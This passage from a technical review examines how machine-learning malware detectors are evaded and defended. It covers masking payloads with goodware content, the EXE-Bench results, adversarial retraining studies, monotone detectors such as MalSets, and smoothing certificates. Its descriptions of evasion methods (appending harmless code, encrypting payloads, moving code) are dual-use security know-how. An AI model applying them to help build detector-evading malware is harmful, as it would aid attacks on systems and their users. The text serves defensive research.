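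Pierazzi and colleagues also built real evasive apps by adding code from harmless apps to malicious ones. These apps evaded both DREBIN, which adds up feature weights, and a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Evading the hardened version took more feature changes, but the resulting apps looked little different from those that evaded the ordinary one, and by most measures of size and complexity they fell within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting altered features overestimates the strength of the defence.

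The change took less than 100 seconds for most apps. A tool in the researchers' system failed on 10.5% to 26.7% of attempts, depending on the setting, but they attributed these failures to bugs in the tool, not to a limit on the attack.

### What the attacker knows

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the model's parameters:

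- With perfect knowledge, also known as the white-box setting, the attacker has all four.
- With limited knowledge (grey-box), the attacker has some of them, for instance the features and a collection of files similar to the training data.
- With zero knowledge (black-box), the attacker knows only roughly what kind of information the detector uses, such as that it reads files without running them.

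The term "black-box" covers two kinds of attacker. Park and Yener use it for one who can submit files to a model and see its output, and who can therefore try different versions and keep the changes that lower the malware score. The other kind has no access to the model and must change a file without being able to test it on the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker can calculate the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each input to move the score fastest.

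Catalano and colleagues made large changes to the malware files and do not report using queries to the target model or its gradients, so the attack was blind in this sense. But they knew that the detectors worked on byte images, and they took their goodware content from a different part of the collection that supplied the training goodware. This is close to what Pierazzi and colleagues call a mimicry attack, in which an attacker with similar data makes an input resemble typical members of the other class. A real attacker might not have goodware that matched the defender's so well, so the experiment may overstate how well blind masking works.

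Blind attacks may still be the realistic ones. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not find a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their view that the most practical attacks are simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Both papers are about network-monitoring systems, which outsiders usually cannot query.

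This finding offers little reassurance to defenders of malware detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not use gradients but assumes they could search in much the same way by trying random changes and keeping the best. If most real attackers know nothing about the model, a method that achieved almost complete evasion without consulting it is a more relevant test than one that needs its parameters.

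### Adversarial machine learning or packing under a new name

Researchers disagree about whether masked files like these belong under adversarial machine learning. Catalano and colleagues call their method an adversarial machine learning attack. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses an equally wide definition that counts packing and code obfuscation as ways to produce adversarial examples.

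The argument for treating evasion as an adversarial-robustness problem is that a masked file is still malware, but the benign content changes the detector's verdict, and does so only because of what the network has learned. If so, the defender should treat the failure as a weakness of the model, train it on evasive samples or change how it combines evidence, and then measure how detection falls as files are modified more heavily.

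The opposing view is that this evasion is mostly packing. Encryption hides a program from any detector that reads only stored bytes, neural network or not, and virus authors were using it in 1987. Even some researchers who work on adversarial attacks leave obfuscation out. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker who avoids it because it can make an app more suspicious, and Herzog and colleagues treat it as out of scope.

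On this view, more training cannot teach a network to recognise content it cannot read, so the defender should detect the packing and then unpack the file or run it in isolation. Li and colleagues, whose Pack-ALM model labels packed files, think detecting packing in general is more promising than recognising particular packers, because malware authors often customise their packers.

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, give a further reason for keeping the two apart. They count an evasion as successful only if the altered program stays similar to the original, measured by the number of edits between them. They argue that large changes leave a pattern that a defender can use to recognise the technique. To test this, they trained a model to tell original programs from altered ones and found that substantial changes can reveal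 the technique.

They also tested whether files altered to evade one detector would evade others. The three detectors were MalConv, a random forest trained on the EMBER features, and ssdeep, which divides a file into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each and compares the result with those of known malware. Files altered to evade any one of the three were poor at evading the other two. A majority vote among the three substantially reduced the attack's success.

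These results may not carry over to masked malware. Salman and colleagues left most of each file unchanged, so ssdeep could still match the unchanged blocks, but encryption changes every block of the payload. Detecting alterations to a file also doesn't show that it is malicious, since much goodware is packed.

In a masked file, the goodware content is an additive attack and the encrypted payload is a form of packing. A defender who treats the whole file as just one of these might address only that part.

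### EXE-Bench

In July 2026, Ponte and colleagues published EXE-Bench, a benchmark for comparing detectors under attack more fairly. Earlier studies had used different data, thresholds and attacks, so nobody could compare their results directly. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same 80% of a set of 749,986 Windows programs from the 2017 EMBER collection.

One of the 30 detectors combines many small decision trees and uses the EMBER features, which include header fields, imported functions, and statistics about bytes and strings. Demetrio and colleagues, who tested a detector of the same kind, count 2,381 features. Another five are neural networks that learn from bytes, including MalConv and the image-based ResNet18. The other 24 are "smoothed" versions of the networks, built to offer guarantees. None of the smoothed versions outperformed the two best ordinary detectors.

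Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1. Ordinary performance is the F1 score on files from the same collection. Performance over time is the average F1 score on programs dated from 2019 to 2022, weighted toward periods with more files. Ponte and colleagues took these programs from a separate collection of 125,921 files, leaving out those whose timestamps looked invalid. Speed is e^(−*t*), where *t* is the average time in seconds that a classification takes on an ordinary processor.

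For the robustness score, Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 programs from the EMBER test set. Some attacks rewrite existing bytes and others add new ones, sometimes megabytes of content from harmless programs. The attacks could query the target detector up to 500 times per file, which makes them black-box attacks in Park and Yener's sense. The researchers also tested every altered file against all the other detectors.

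They measure the size of a change by the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other. If somebody inserts 100 bytes at the start of a file, nearly every later byte moves to a new position, but the distance is only 100. For a set *D* of altered files, the detection rate at a budget of *ε* bytes is

*DR*(*ε*) = (1 / |*D*|) Σᵢ *I*(*f*(*x*ᵢ′) = 1 and *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ′) ≤ *ε*),

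where |*D*| is the number of files in the set and *I* is 1 if the detector flags the altered file *x*ᵢ′ and the change is within the budget, and 0 otherwise. The formula only makes sense if *D* contains just the files altered within that budget, as the researchers' description suggests. Otherwise every file with a larger change would count as missed, even if the detector caught it.

The robustness score is the average detection rate over all budgets up to *E*, the largest change in the benchmark:

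*R* = (1 / *E*) ∫ *DR*(*ε*) d*ε*, with *ε* running from 0 to *E*.

If *E* were 4 million bytes, and a detector caught 90% of the altered files at every budget up to 1 million bytes and 10% at every larger one, its score would be (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) / 4 = 0.3. Budgets of up to 4,000 bytes would make up only about a thousandth of the range, so the score mostly reflects how well a detector performs against very large additions.

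The table gives the results for the six detectors without smoothing. The overall score is the mean of the other four.

| Detector | Ordinary performance | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
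| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| AvastConv | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

On ordinary files, ResNet18 is almost as good as the detector with EMBER features, but it has practically no robustness. Even the weakest attacks, which change relatively few bytes, defeated it. A short insertion shifts all the bytes after it to new places in the image, which probably makes the model more vulnerable. Ponte and colleagues strongly advise against using image-based detectors in products. ResNet18 still gets an overall score of 0.61 because it is fast and accurate on unaltered files, so the score understates this weakness.

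Ponte and colleagues conclude from the success of the EMBER features that expert knowledge still matters in this field. BBDNN is almost as robust even though it learns directly from bytes, which makes its result harder to interpret. It reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that much of the added content fell outside this window. If so, BBDNN was robust because it did not read that content, and it would also miss malicious content beyond that point.

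A network of the same design also held up better than MalConv in tests by Demetrio and colleagues, who offer another explanation. They suggest that the network keeps track of where in the file a pattern occurs, whereas in MalConv a strong response anywhere can outweigh the rest. They also found that versions trained on more than ten times as many files were little more robust than those trained on EMBER.

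Ponte and colleagues tried to select only unpacked programs for the 5,000 in their robustness test, to avoid corrupting packed or obfuscated files. They identified them with Detect It Easy, a tool that recognises packers. It missed almost all the low-entropy packed malware in Li and colleagues' tests, so the 5,000 may include a few packed programs. In the rest, a detector could read all the malicious content except any bytes that an attack had rewritten.

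EXE-Bench measures resistance to added and rewritten content, but it doesn't test hidden payloads. ResNet18's score is relevant to the Salento experiment because it suggests that an image network can fail badly even when the malware is not encrypted. However, the benchmark's attacks could adjust each file to the detector, and the Salento masking did not. The EMBER features' score of 0.80 doesn't show that they would detect masked malware, because encryption would hide many of them, such as the payload's strings and imported functions.

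Adding packed malware to the test would not be enough to close this gap, because *DR*(*ε*) counts only malicious files. A detector that flagged every packed program could get a nearly perfect score, and only a separate test on packed goodware would show that it relies on packing.

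## Retraining detectors on evasive samples

The ordinary detectors in EXE-Bench learned only from unaltered files. In adversarial training, a defender collects evasive samples, labels them as malware, adds them to the training data and trains the detector again. Catalano and colleagues tried this defence after their networks missed almost all the masked malware.

### How adversarial training works

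A classifier trained without masked malware has not learned to connect such files with malice. Adversarial training is meant to fill this gap by adding evasive samples to the training data. It keeps the detector's design and doesn't slow down its verdicts. Earlier results give the method some support, since retraining helped Dillon's network against added benign features and Brosolo and colleagues' network against packing.

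*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks. Most of the defences came from image recognition and worked poorly on malware, with the exception of adversarial training.

In its full form, the method repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled files.
2. For each file chosen for alteration, look for a permitted change that makes the current network's verdict as wrong as possible.
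3. Give the altered file the same label as the original.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors on both versions.

The search in step 2 starts afresh for each batch, because changes that misled an earlier version of the network may no longer work. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), an early application to malware, treats training as this kind of contest, in which one side minimises the error that the other maximises. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

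Σ [*λ* · max *L*(*f*(*x*′, *θ*), *y*) + (1 − *λ*) · *L*(*f*(*x*, *θ*), *y*)],

where *x* is a file, *y* its label and *x*′ any permitted alteration of it. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network is, and *λ*, often 0.5, sets the weight of the altered files. Suppose a network gives a malicious file a malware score of 0.9 and its altered version 0.1. With the usual loss, −ln(score), the two losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so the altered version has far more influence on the next adjustment.

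A cheaper form skips the contest. The defender makes one set of evasive samples, adds it to the training data and retrains once.

### The second round of the Salento experiment

Catalano and colleagues added the masked files from the first round to the training sets, retrained all six networks and tested them on a second generation of masked files. If they added every first-round file, masked malware would have made up about 9% of the Linux training set and 4% of the Windows one.

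| Detector | Evasion before | Evasion after | Caught after | Mean margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 591 | −0.980 |
| Linux, ResNet50v2 | 100% | 95.53% | 27 of 591 | −0.772 |
| Linux, InceptionV3 | 100% | 68.87% | 184 of 591 | −0.266 |
| Windows, VGG16 | 99.59% | 9.03% | 443 of 487 | 0.580 |
| Windows, ResNet50v2 | 93.42% | 99.56% | 2 of 487 | −0.926 |
| Windows, InceptionV3 | 97.53% | 31.83% | 332 of 487 | 0.215 |

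The rates for ResNet50v2 differ slightly from its counts, which give 95.43% and 99.59%.

VGG16 improved the most on Windows and not at all on Linux. ResNet50v2 got worse on Windows, catching 2 masked files, down from 32. The researchers call the benefit severely unpredictable and consider the remaining evasion rates too high for such detectors to be reliable. They give only one result per network, but two training runs of the same design can differ. Several runs of each would show how much of the variation comes from the design and how much from chance.

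They also see support for their earlier suggestion that the networks that do best on ordinary malware are the most fragile. The pattern is clearer than in the first round, since the most accurate network on each platform now has the highest evasion rate. But with three networks per platform, that would happen by chance one time in nine.

The researchers acknowledge that the defender knew the attack, which makes the test a best case for the defence. They do not make clear how much the two generations overlap in malware or goodware content. Since the payloads were encrypted, the successful networks probably learned to recognise something the masking leaves in every file, such as the small restoring program. If so, the protection may not extend to files masked with a different tool.

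The second round also contained no goodware, so VGG16's better result on Windows may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag any file. Testing this cleanly would require new goodware, because the masked files used for retraining contained parts of the harmless programs in the original test set, labeled as malware.

Retraining shifted the classifiers' scores somewhat even where it hardly changed their verdicts. For ResNet50v2 on Linux, the average malware score of masked files rose from about 0.0001 to 0.11. A lower threshold would have caught more of these files, but how many more false alarms it would have caused is unknown.

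### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, tested the full method on MalConv with three published attacks. One replaces instructions with equivalent ones, another moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect, and the third appends bytes that never run. In all three, the attacker knows the whole network and keeps the changes that mislead it most.

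Each training batch was half ordinary files and half altered ones. The team then attacked every retrained network with all three methods, using 100 malicious files held out from training. A follow-up paper by Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, lists the results for the most robust network from each kind of training. Evasion rates in the table are for attacks in which the code-moving and appending methods may enlarge a file by up to 5%. Detection is the share of ordinary malware caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

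| Training | Instructions replaced | Code moved | Bytes appended | Detection | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Plus replaced instructions | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Plus moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Plus appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| Plus all three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
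| Plus blocks of misleading bytes (2024) | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Each kind of training worked best or nearly best against its own attack, but protected unevenly against the others. Training on replaced instructions did almost nothing against appended bytes, whereas training on moved code helped somewhat. Lucas and colleagues explain that moving code and appending bytes both put a continuous block of misleading bytes into the file. The network trained on all three attacks also did better against changes that were not in its training, such as renamed file sections, catching 49% of those files compared with 23% for the original network.

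Training on weak evasive samples was often enough to make detectors resist stronger attacks. Training on samples altered by a single round of code-moving changes cut the average success of the full 200-round attack from 90% to 30%, and ten rounds cut it to 9%. The changes had to be chosen to mislead the detector. After training on samples with randomly moved code, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time.

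Altering training files too much can make a detector far worse. After the network was trained on files with up to 5% appended bytes, its detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%. It also became less resistant to the attack, because the threshold for 0.1% false alarms had moved to a level that malware could easily score below.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because the altered programs must still work. At the speed of earlier tools, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues cut this to between one and ten days by improving the code, stopping the attacks early and spreading the work over 13 servers. The times in the table are their later estimates of the total computation.

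The 2024 method avoids most of this work by training on files that don't have to run. It inserts blocks of misleading bytes where the network is most sensitive and randomly hides parts of the input, so that the network can't rely on a few bytes. It produced the most robust network in the table, with no loss of detection. Its advantage is probably somewhat overstated, though, because the team trained 375 such networks and picked the one that did best on the same 100 test files. The test set is also small, so a measured evasion rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

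All three attacks work only on unpacked programs, so neither paper shows how adversarial training affects the detection of malware with an encrypted payload. Lucas and colleagues suggest combining their networks with a good unpacker.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested a detector closer to the Salento ones, a ResNet-18 network that learned from byte images and received 500 newly labelled files each month. Small changes to the pixels evaded it every time, and changes to the way a program calls its own functions evaded it 13% of the time. Suitable training cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and about 5%, respectively. But networks trained against the program changes still missed every file with altered pixels, and training against altered pixels gave no consistent protection against the program changes.

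The protection was narrow even within one attack. Some networks trained on pixel changes of up to two brightness levels failed completely when the attacker could change pixels by up to eight. Pixel attacks alter the picture without producing a working program, so this result is better evidence of how narrowly networks learn than of a practical threat.

The faster way of training against program changes took about three times as long as training the undefended network and kept detection of ordinary malware within 4% of that network's. A more thorough version took 77 times as long and lowered detection by 32 to 44%, while reducing evasion only from about 5% to 3%.

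*REPLICANT* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its training samples came from an automated attacker that tried many combinations of changes, and the hardened classifiers also resisted an attacker not used in training. The paper attributes this to the variety of the samples, which fits the 2023 results, in which training on three attacks gave broader protection than training on one. Training lowered performance at first, but most of the classifiers then coped slightly better as malware changed over time.

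Such tests are still uncommon. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) finds that few studies have examined adversarial training as a defence against malware, and that existing evaluations generate training and test samples with the same attacks. The second round at Salento has this weakness.

### The Bari study

In *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025) used separate attacks for training and testing. They represented each Windows program by its EMBER features and trained a network on 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs. They then slightly changed the malware's feature values in the direction that misled this network, without building any altered programs, and trained a second network on both the original and altered features.

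The tests used 13,541 malicious and 13,494 harmless programs from other collections, plus working evasive malware from five attacks not used in training. An earlier study had made the evasive files to fool MalConv.

On ordinary files, adversarial training raised accuracy from 91.90% to 93.77%. The share of malware caught rose from 84.17% to 88.49%, while precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 99.60% to 98.98%. The retrained network missed about 585 fewer malicious programs, but its false alarms rose from about 46 to 124. Lobascio and colleagues consider this worthwhile. However, the retrained network may not be better at distinguishing malware from harmless files, because lowering the original network's detection threshold might have had the same effect. Only a comparison at the same false positive rate could show whether it is better. The harmless test programs also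 date from 2017 and 2018, before the training files, so the false alarm rate on newer software could be different.

The paper also reports better accuracy in all five tests with evasive malware. But each of those tests includes the 27,035 ordinary files, on which the second network was already better. Subtracting the errors on those files leaves the errors on the evasive ones. For four attacks that add or rewrite bytes, the evasion rate fell from 9–13% to 6–7% after adversarial training. For GAMMA, which injects content from harmless programs, it was 26% before and 27% after.

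This calculation relies on the published accuracy. The precision figures in the same tests fall when malware is added to an unchanged set of goodware, which cannot happen if the scoring is right. Some missed malware was probably counted as false alarms.

The training did not help against GAMMA, the attack most like masking because it also uses goodware content. The injected content probably changes many features by large amounts, while the training samples had only small changes. The study is therefore evidence that training on small artificial alterations can protect against small real ones, but it gives no reason to expect protection against masked files.

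Training on real evasive programs had not worked better in a 2024 study by Imran, Appice and Malerba, which Lobascio and colleagues describe. The study used the same five attacks for training and testing. The retrained detector became less accurate on ordinary files, and it recognised evasive malware slightly better for only two of the attacks.

### The danger of wrong labels

Retraining also depends on correct labels. By definition, some detector misclassifies evasive malware as harmless, so a defender who labels new files with existing detectors may add it to the training data as goodware.

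In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) found that the evasion rate rose from 26.1% to 92.8% when mislabelled evasive samples made up 0.5% of the training data. The F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Training on correctly labelled evasive samples lowered the evasion rate.

The size of the jump may be specific to this collection, which contains many similar files from a few malware families. The same classifier caught only 28% of the malware in the researchers' other, more varied collection, where evasion was already 72.9% before they added any mislabelled samples.

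The result supports checking the labels of suspicious files by some means other than the detector's own verdict, such as running them in isolation. It also supports keeping a separate set of known evasive files with confirmed labels and testing every new version of the detector on it before release.

### When retraining helps

Retraining helps most when new files resemble those in training and the detector can still read some evidence of malice. The best example is the code-moving attack, where retraining cut evasion from 99% to 11% when files could grow by 5%. Training on varied samples probably widens the protection.

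When the payload is fully encrypted, retraining can teach a detector only about the rest of the file, so the detector works much like a signature for a masking tool. This can still be useful because it forces the attacker to change tools, and the defender can retrain when new samples arrive. Its value depends on how quickly the attacker can change the tool and how long the defender needs to collect and label the new files.

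Several measurements would show whether the benefit lasts:

- **False alarms on new goodware.** The evasion rate before and after retraining should come from the same false positive rate, with packed goodware counted separately.
- **An attack that was not in training.** For masked malware, this means files from a different masking tool.
- **A fresh attack on the retrained detector.** Evasive files that were made to mislead the old version say little about the new one.
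- **Later files and repeated training.** The test should include malware and goodware from the months after retraining, and several training runs, since the Salento results varied so much from one network to another.

Herzog and colleagues retrain each Android detector every month and attack each monthly version separately, counting only malware that the version had detected before the attack. In a further test, they replace the original samples with versions altered to evade detection in the data used for later retraining.

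A similar test of the Salento networks would start with the retrained VGG16 on Windows. If it still caught about 91% of masked files with a 1% false positive rate on new goodware, the second round would be good evidence that retraining works against a known tool. If it also caught most files masked by a tool absent from its training data, it would have learned something about masking in general.

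## Detectors with guarantees against added or altered content

Retraining protects a detector against the kinds of evasive file already collected. Some researchers instead design the detector so that certain changes cannot alter its verdict, whatever content the attacker picks. Monotone detectors do this for any amount of added content. Smoothed detectors also cover rewritten content, but only up to a limited size.

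### Why added content cannot lower a monotone score

In a monotone detector, adding content can raise the malware score or leave it alone, but never lower it. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *o* any set of added features, the score *f* satisfies

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

Malware that scores above the threshold therefore stays above it. The simplest way to get this property is to add up feature weights and allow none to be negative.

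In the earlier worked example, a malicious feature scored +4, each benign feature scored −0.5, and the detector flagged totals above 0. A monotone version cannot have negative weights, so suppose benign features now score 0.

| Version of the program | Ordinary score | Monotone score | Monotone verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | Malware |
| Eight benign features added | −1 | 4 | Malware |
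| Malicious feature hidden | −1 | 0 | Harmless |
| Both changes | −5 | 0 | Harmless |

The retrained detector in that example reached the same scores by learning to ignore benign features. A retrained network may still give a negative weight to a feature absent from its evasive training samples, whereas the monotone rule allows no negative weights. Neither detector can recognize the malware once the malicious feature is hidden.

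*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves a more general version. It defines a detector as robust if no sequence of changes available to the attacker can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. This is guaranteed if none of the changes lowers any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises.

The paper also proves a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one working on suitably transformed features. For example, the only feature can be the robust detector's own verdict, 1 for malware and 0 for harmless. No change available to the attacker can lower it from 1 to 0, so it meets the condition. Limiting a search to monotone detectors therefore doesn't exclude any robust ones, but the result doesn't help in finding useful features.

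The guarantee requires features that never decrease when content is added. Suppose 10 of a file's 100 readable characters are the letter x. Adding 100 other characters lowers the share of x from 10% to 5%. The EMBER feature set includes such shares. In the paper's tests on EMBER features, a monotone network resisted attack on 71.5% of malicious files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

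Byte images don't meet the condition either, because added content changes how the original program appears in the picture. Non-negative weights in an image network would therefore provide no guarantee.

In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues proposed a MalConv with non-negative weights in its final layer. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, warn that this defence breaks if the network ends in softmax, because softmax depends on the difference between the malware score and the goodware score. If the malware score is 4 and the goodware score is 1, the probability of malware is 0.95. Added content that leaves the malware score at 4 but raises the goodware score to 6 lowers the probability to 0.12, even though no weight is negative.

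### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues' account of cancellation and accumulation led them to a monotone detector for Android apps called MalSets, published in November 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A general text model turns each feature string in the app into 3,072 numbers. The researchers do not retrain this model.
2. A small network, which they do train, turns those numbers into 200 values, none of them negative.
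3. For each of the 200 channels, max-pooling keeps the largest value that any feature produced.
4. A final layer multiplies the 200 results by non-negative weights and adds them up.

Step 3 gives, for every channel *j*,

*r*ⱼ(*S* ∪ *o*) = max(*r*ⱼ(*S*), *r*ⱼ(*o*)) ≥ *r*ⱼ(*S*).

Suppose a hypothetical app has two channels with pooled values of 3 and 1, and added code produces 0 and 5 in those channels. Max-pooling keeps the larger value in each, so the pooled values become 3 and 5. With final weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the score rises from 1.7 to 2.5. If the second weight were −0.5, the score would fall from 1 to −1, so max-pooling alone does not prevent added code from lowering the score.

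Only the final layer has to follow the monotone rule. The network in step 2 processes each feature separately, so adding a feature cannot change the values computed for the others, and the network's weights can be learned without constraints. Because step 1 accepts any string, MalSets can also use features that first appeared after training. In the data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were absent from the training year.

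The dataset contains 224,965 apps from Google Play, about one in ten of them malicious. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from the 30 months starting in July 2022. Five attacks could insert up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps into each malicious one. The table shows the average share of previously detected malware that escaped detection after an attack, for MalSets and for the same design without the constraint on its final layer.

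| Attack | How it picks the code to add | Unconstrained version | MalSets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random | 46.9% | 0% |
| Informed random | At random, from fragments that change at least one feature | 54.1% | 0% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a fragment only if the score falls | 71.0% | 0% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's answers | 31.7% | 0% |
| APG | The fragment that lowers the score most, with full knowledge of the model | 96.5% | 0% |

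The zeros follow from the inequality, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program behaves as designed. The loss in detection performance is more informative. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4 out of 100, compared with 48.1 for the unconstrained version. A detector that caught 38.4% of the malware and was right in 38.4% of its alarms would also score 38.4. Even 48.1 is low, although this test follows detectors over several years and is much harder than a random split of the data.

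Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how often attackers use such methods. Herzog and colleagues also tested an attacker who altered every malicious app with APG, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4. The constraint lowers F1 by about ten points when no apps are altered and raises it by between two and eight when all malicious apps are.

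Earlier kinds of monotone detector usually lost more. The table compares four ordinary detectors with their monotone versions, none of which any attack evaded.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature weights (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
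| Max-pooled network with text model (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

MalSets' relative loss is barely smaller than the simple weighted sum's, so its lead comes mostly from starting with a stronger detector. DeepDrebin lost the most because the weights in all its layers had to be non-negative. When the researchers constrained only its last layer, F1 was still just 17.5 and APG evaded it every time, because added features could cancel malicious ones in the first layer.

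Results on Windows programs also vary. Incer and colleagues (2018), cited by Herzog and colleagues, reported that monotone decision trees lowered the detection rate by about 13%. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured 88.36% accuracy for the non-negative MalConv and 98.61% for the ordinary one. Gibert and colleagues could not reproduce the original results for the non-negative model and left it out of their comparison.

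Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature that a monotone detector extracts from a malicious one, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues put the share of malware affected at 32% when detectors use only 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with every string. This is good evidence for giving a monotone detector as many features as possible.

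The guarantee does not protect the training data, where an attacker could plant harmless apps with malicious features in them.

### ERDALT

An attacker can lower the values of many useful features. In August 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* introduced ERDALT, which tries to repair such features. If an attacker replaces a call to one system function with a call to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls by 1 and the count for the other rises by 1. Neither count is safe, but their sum does not change.

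ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of evasive files. It computes how each file's features differ from those of the original, then trains a first layer, which only forms weighted sums, to turn every difference into numbers that are zero or positive. A monotone network scores the result. If an attacker makes several such changes, *δ*₁, *δ*₂ and so on, the output of the first layer *L* changes by *L*(*δ*₁) + *L*(*δ*₂) + …. No term is negative, so the score cannot fall.

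The proof holds only if training covered every change attackers can make and each change has the same effect on every program's features. The paper therefore calls ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

The test used EMBER features and 1,033 evasive examples. The researchers then ran eight published attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. ERDALT resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and had a slightly higher AUC (93.0% against 91.6%).

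A simpler method did at least as well. The researchers discarded every feature whose value decreased in any of the training attacks and trained a random forest on the rest. It had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack evaded it. The test used 200 files, so this result is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%. The training and test attacks also appear to come from the same toolkit, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method detects unfamiliar attacks.

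The paper's most cautious design uses 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to lower, including the number of imported functions. A monotone network on these features resisted every attack, but its AUC was only 69.0%. The paper assumes that removing imports requires a program's source code, but packing hides most imports without it.

### Smoothing with randomly altered copies

A robustness certificate is a proof, usually for one particular file, that no change within a stated limit can change the detector's verdict. The usual method is smoothing, in which the detector classifies many versions of the file, each containing only part of the original information, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change cannot affect enough versions to reverse it.

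*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes altered versions of a file by deleting bytes at random. With a deletion probability of 99.5%, a copy of a one-megabyte file keeps only about 5,000 bytes, in their original order. *RS-Del* trains MalConv on such copies so that the classifier can still classify them.

If an attacker changes *r* bytes, the chance that a random copy has lost all of them is *p*ʳ, where *p* is the deletion probability. For 128 bytes and *p* = 0.995, this is about 53%. More than half of the copies are then free of the attacker's bytes. If nearly all copies of the original file were classified as malware, the majority survives. For a majority vote, the guarantee holds as long as

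*μ* − 1 + *p*ʳ ≥ ½,

where *μ* is the share of copies classified as malware. It covers inserted, deleted and replaced bytes anywhere in the file. Because the researchers estimate *μ* from a sample of copies, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered files, known as clean accuracy, and the number of changed bytes the certificate covers for a typical file.

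| Deletion probability | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | None |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a deletion probability of 99.5%, the guarantee covers about 0.06% of a typical file, and 91% of the test files are classified correctly with a certificate for at least 128 bytes. On a harder collection, a deletion probability of 99% gave the same 68-byte guarantee, but accuracy on unmodified files was only 86.9%.

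These medians are almost at the maximum. When *p* is 0.995, the formula allows at most 138 bytes, even if every copy votes for malware. However well the classifier is trained, a larger guarantee requires deleting more, and each copy can keep at most a share of about 0.69 / *r* of the bytes. To withstand a change as large as the file itself, the copies would have to keep less than one byte each on average.

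Huang and colleagues raised the median guarantee for malware about fourfold, to 582 bytes, without losing accuracy, by requiring fewer votes for a malicious verdict. This makes sense because attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged. However, masking can add megabytes, far more than the guarantee covers.

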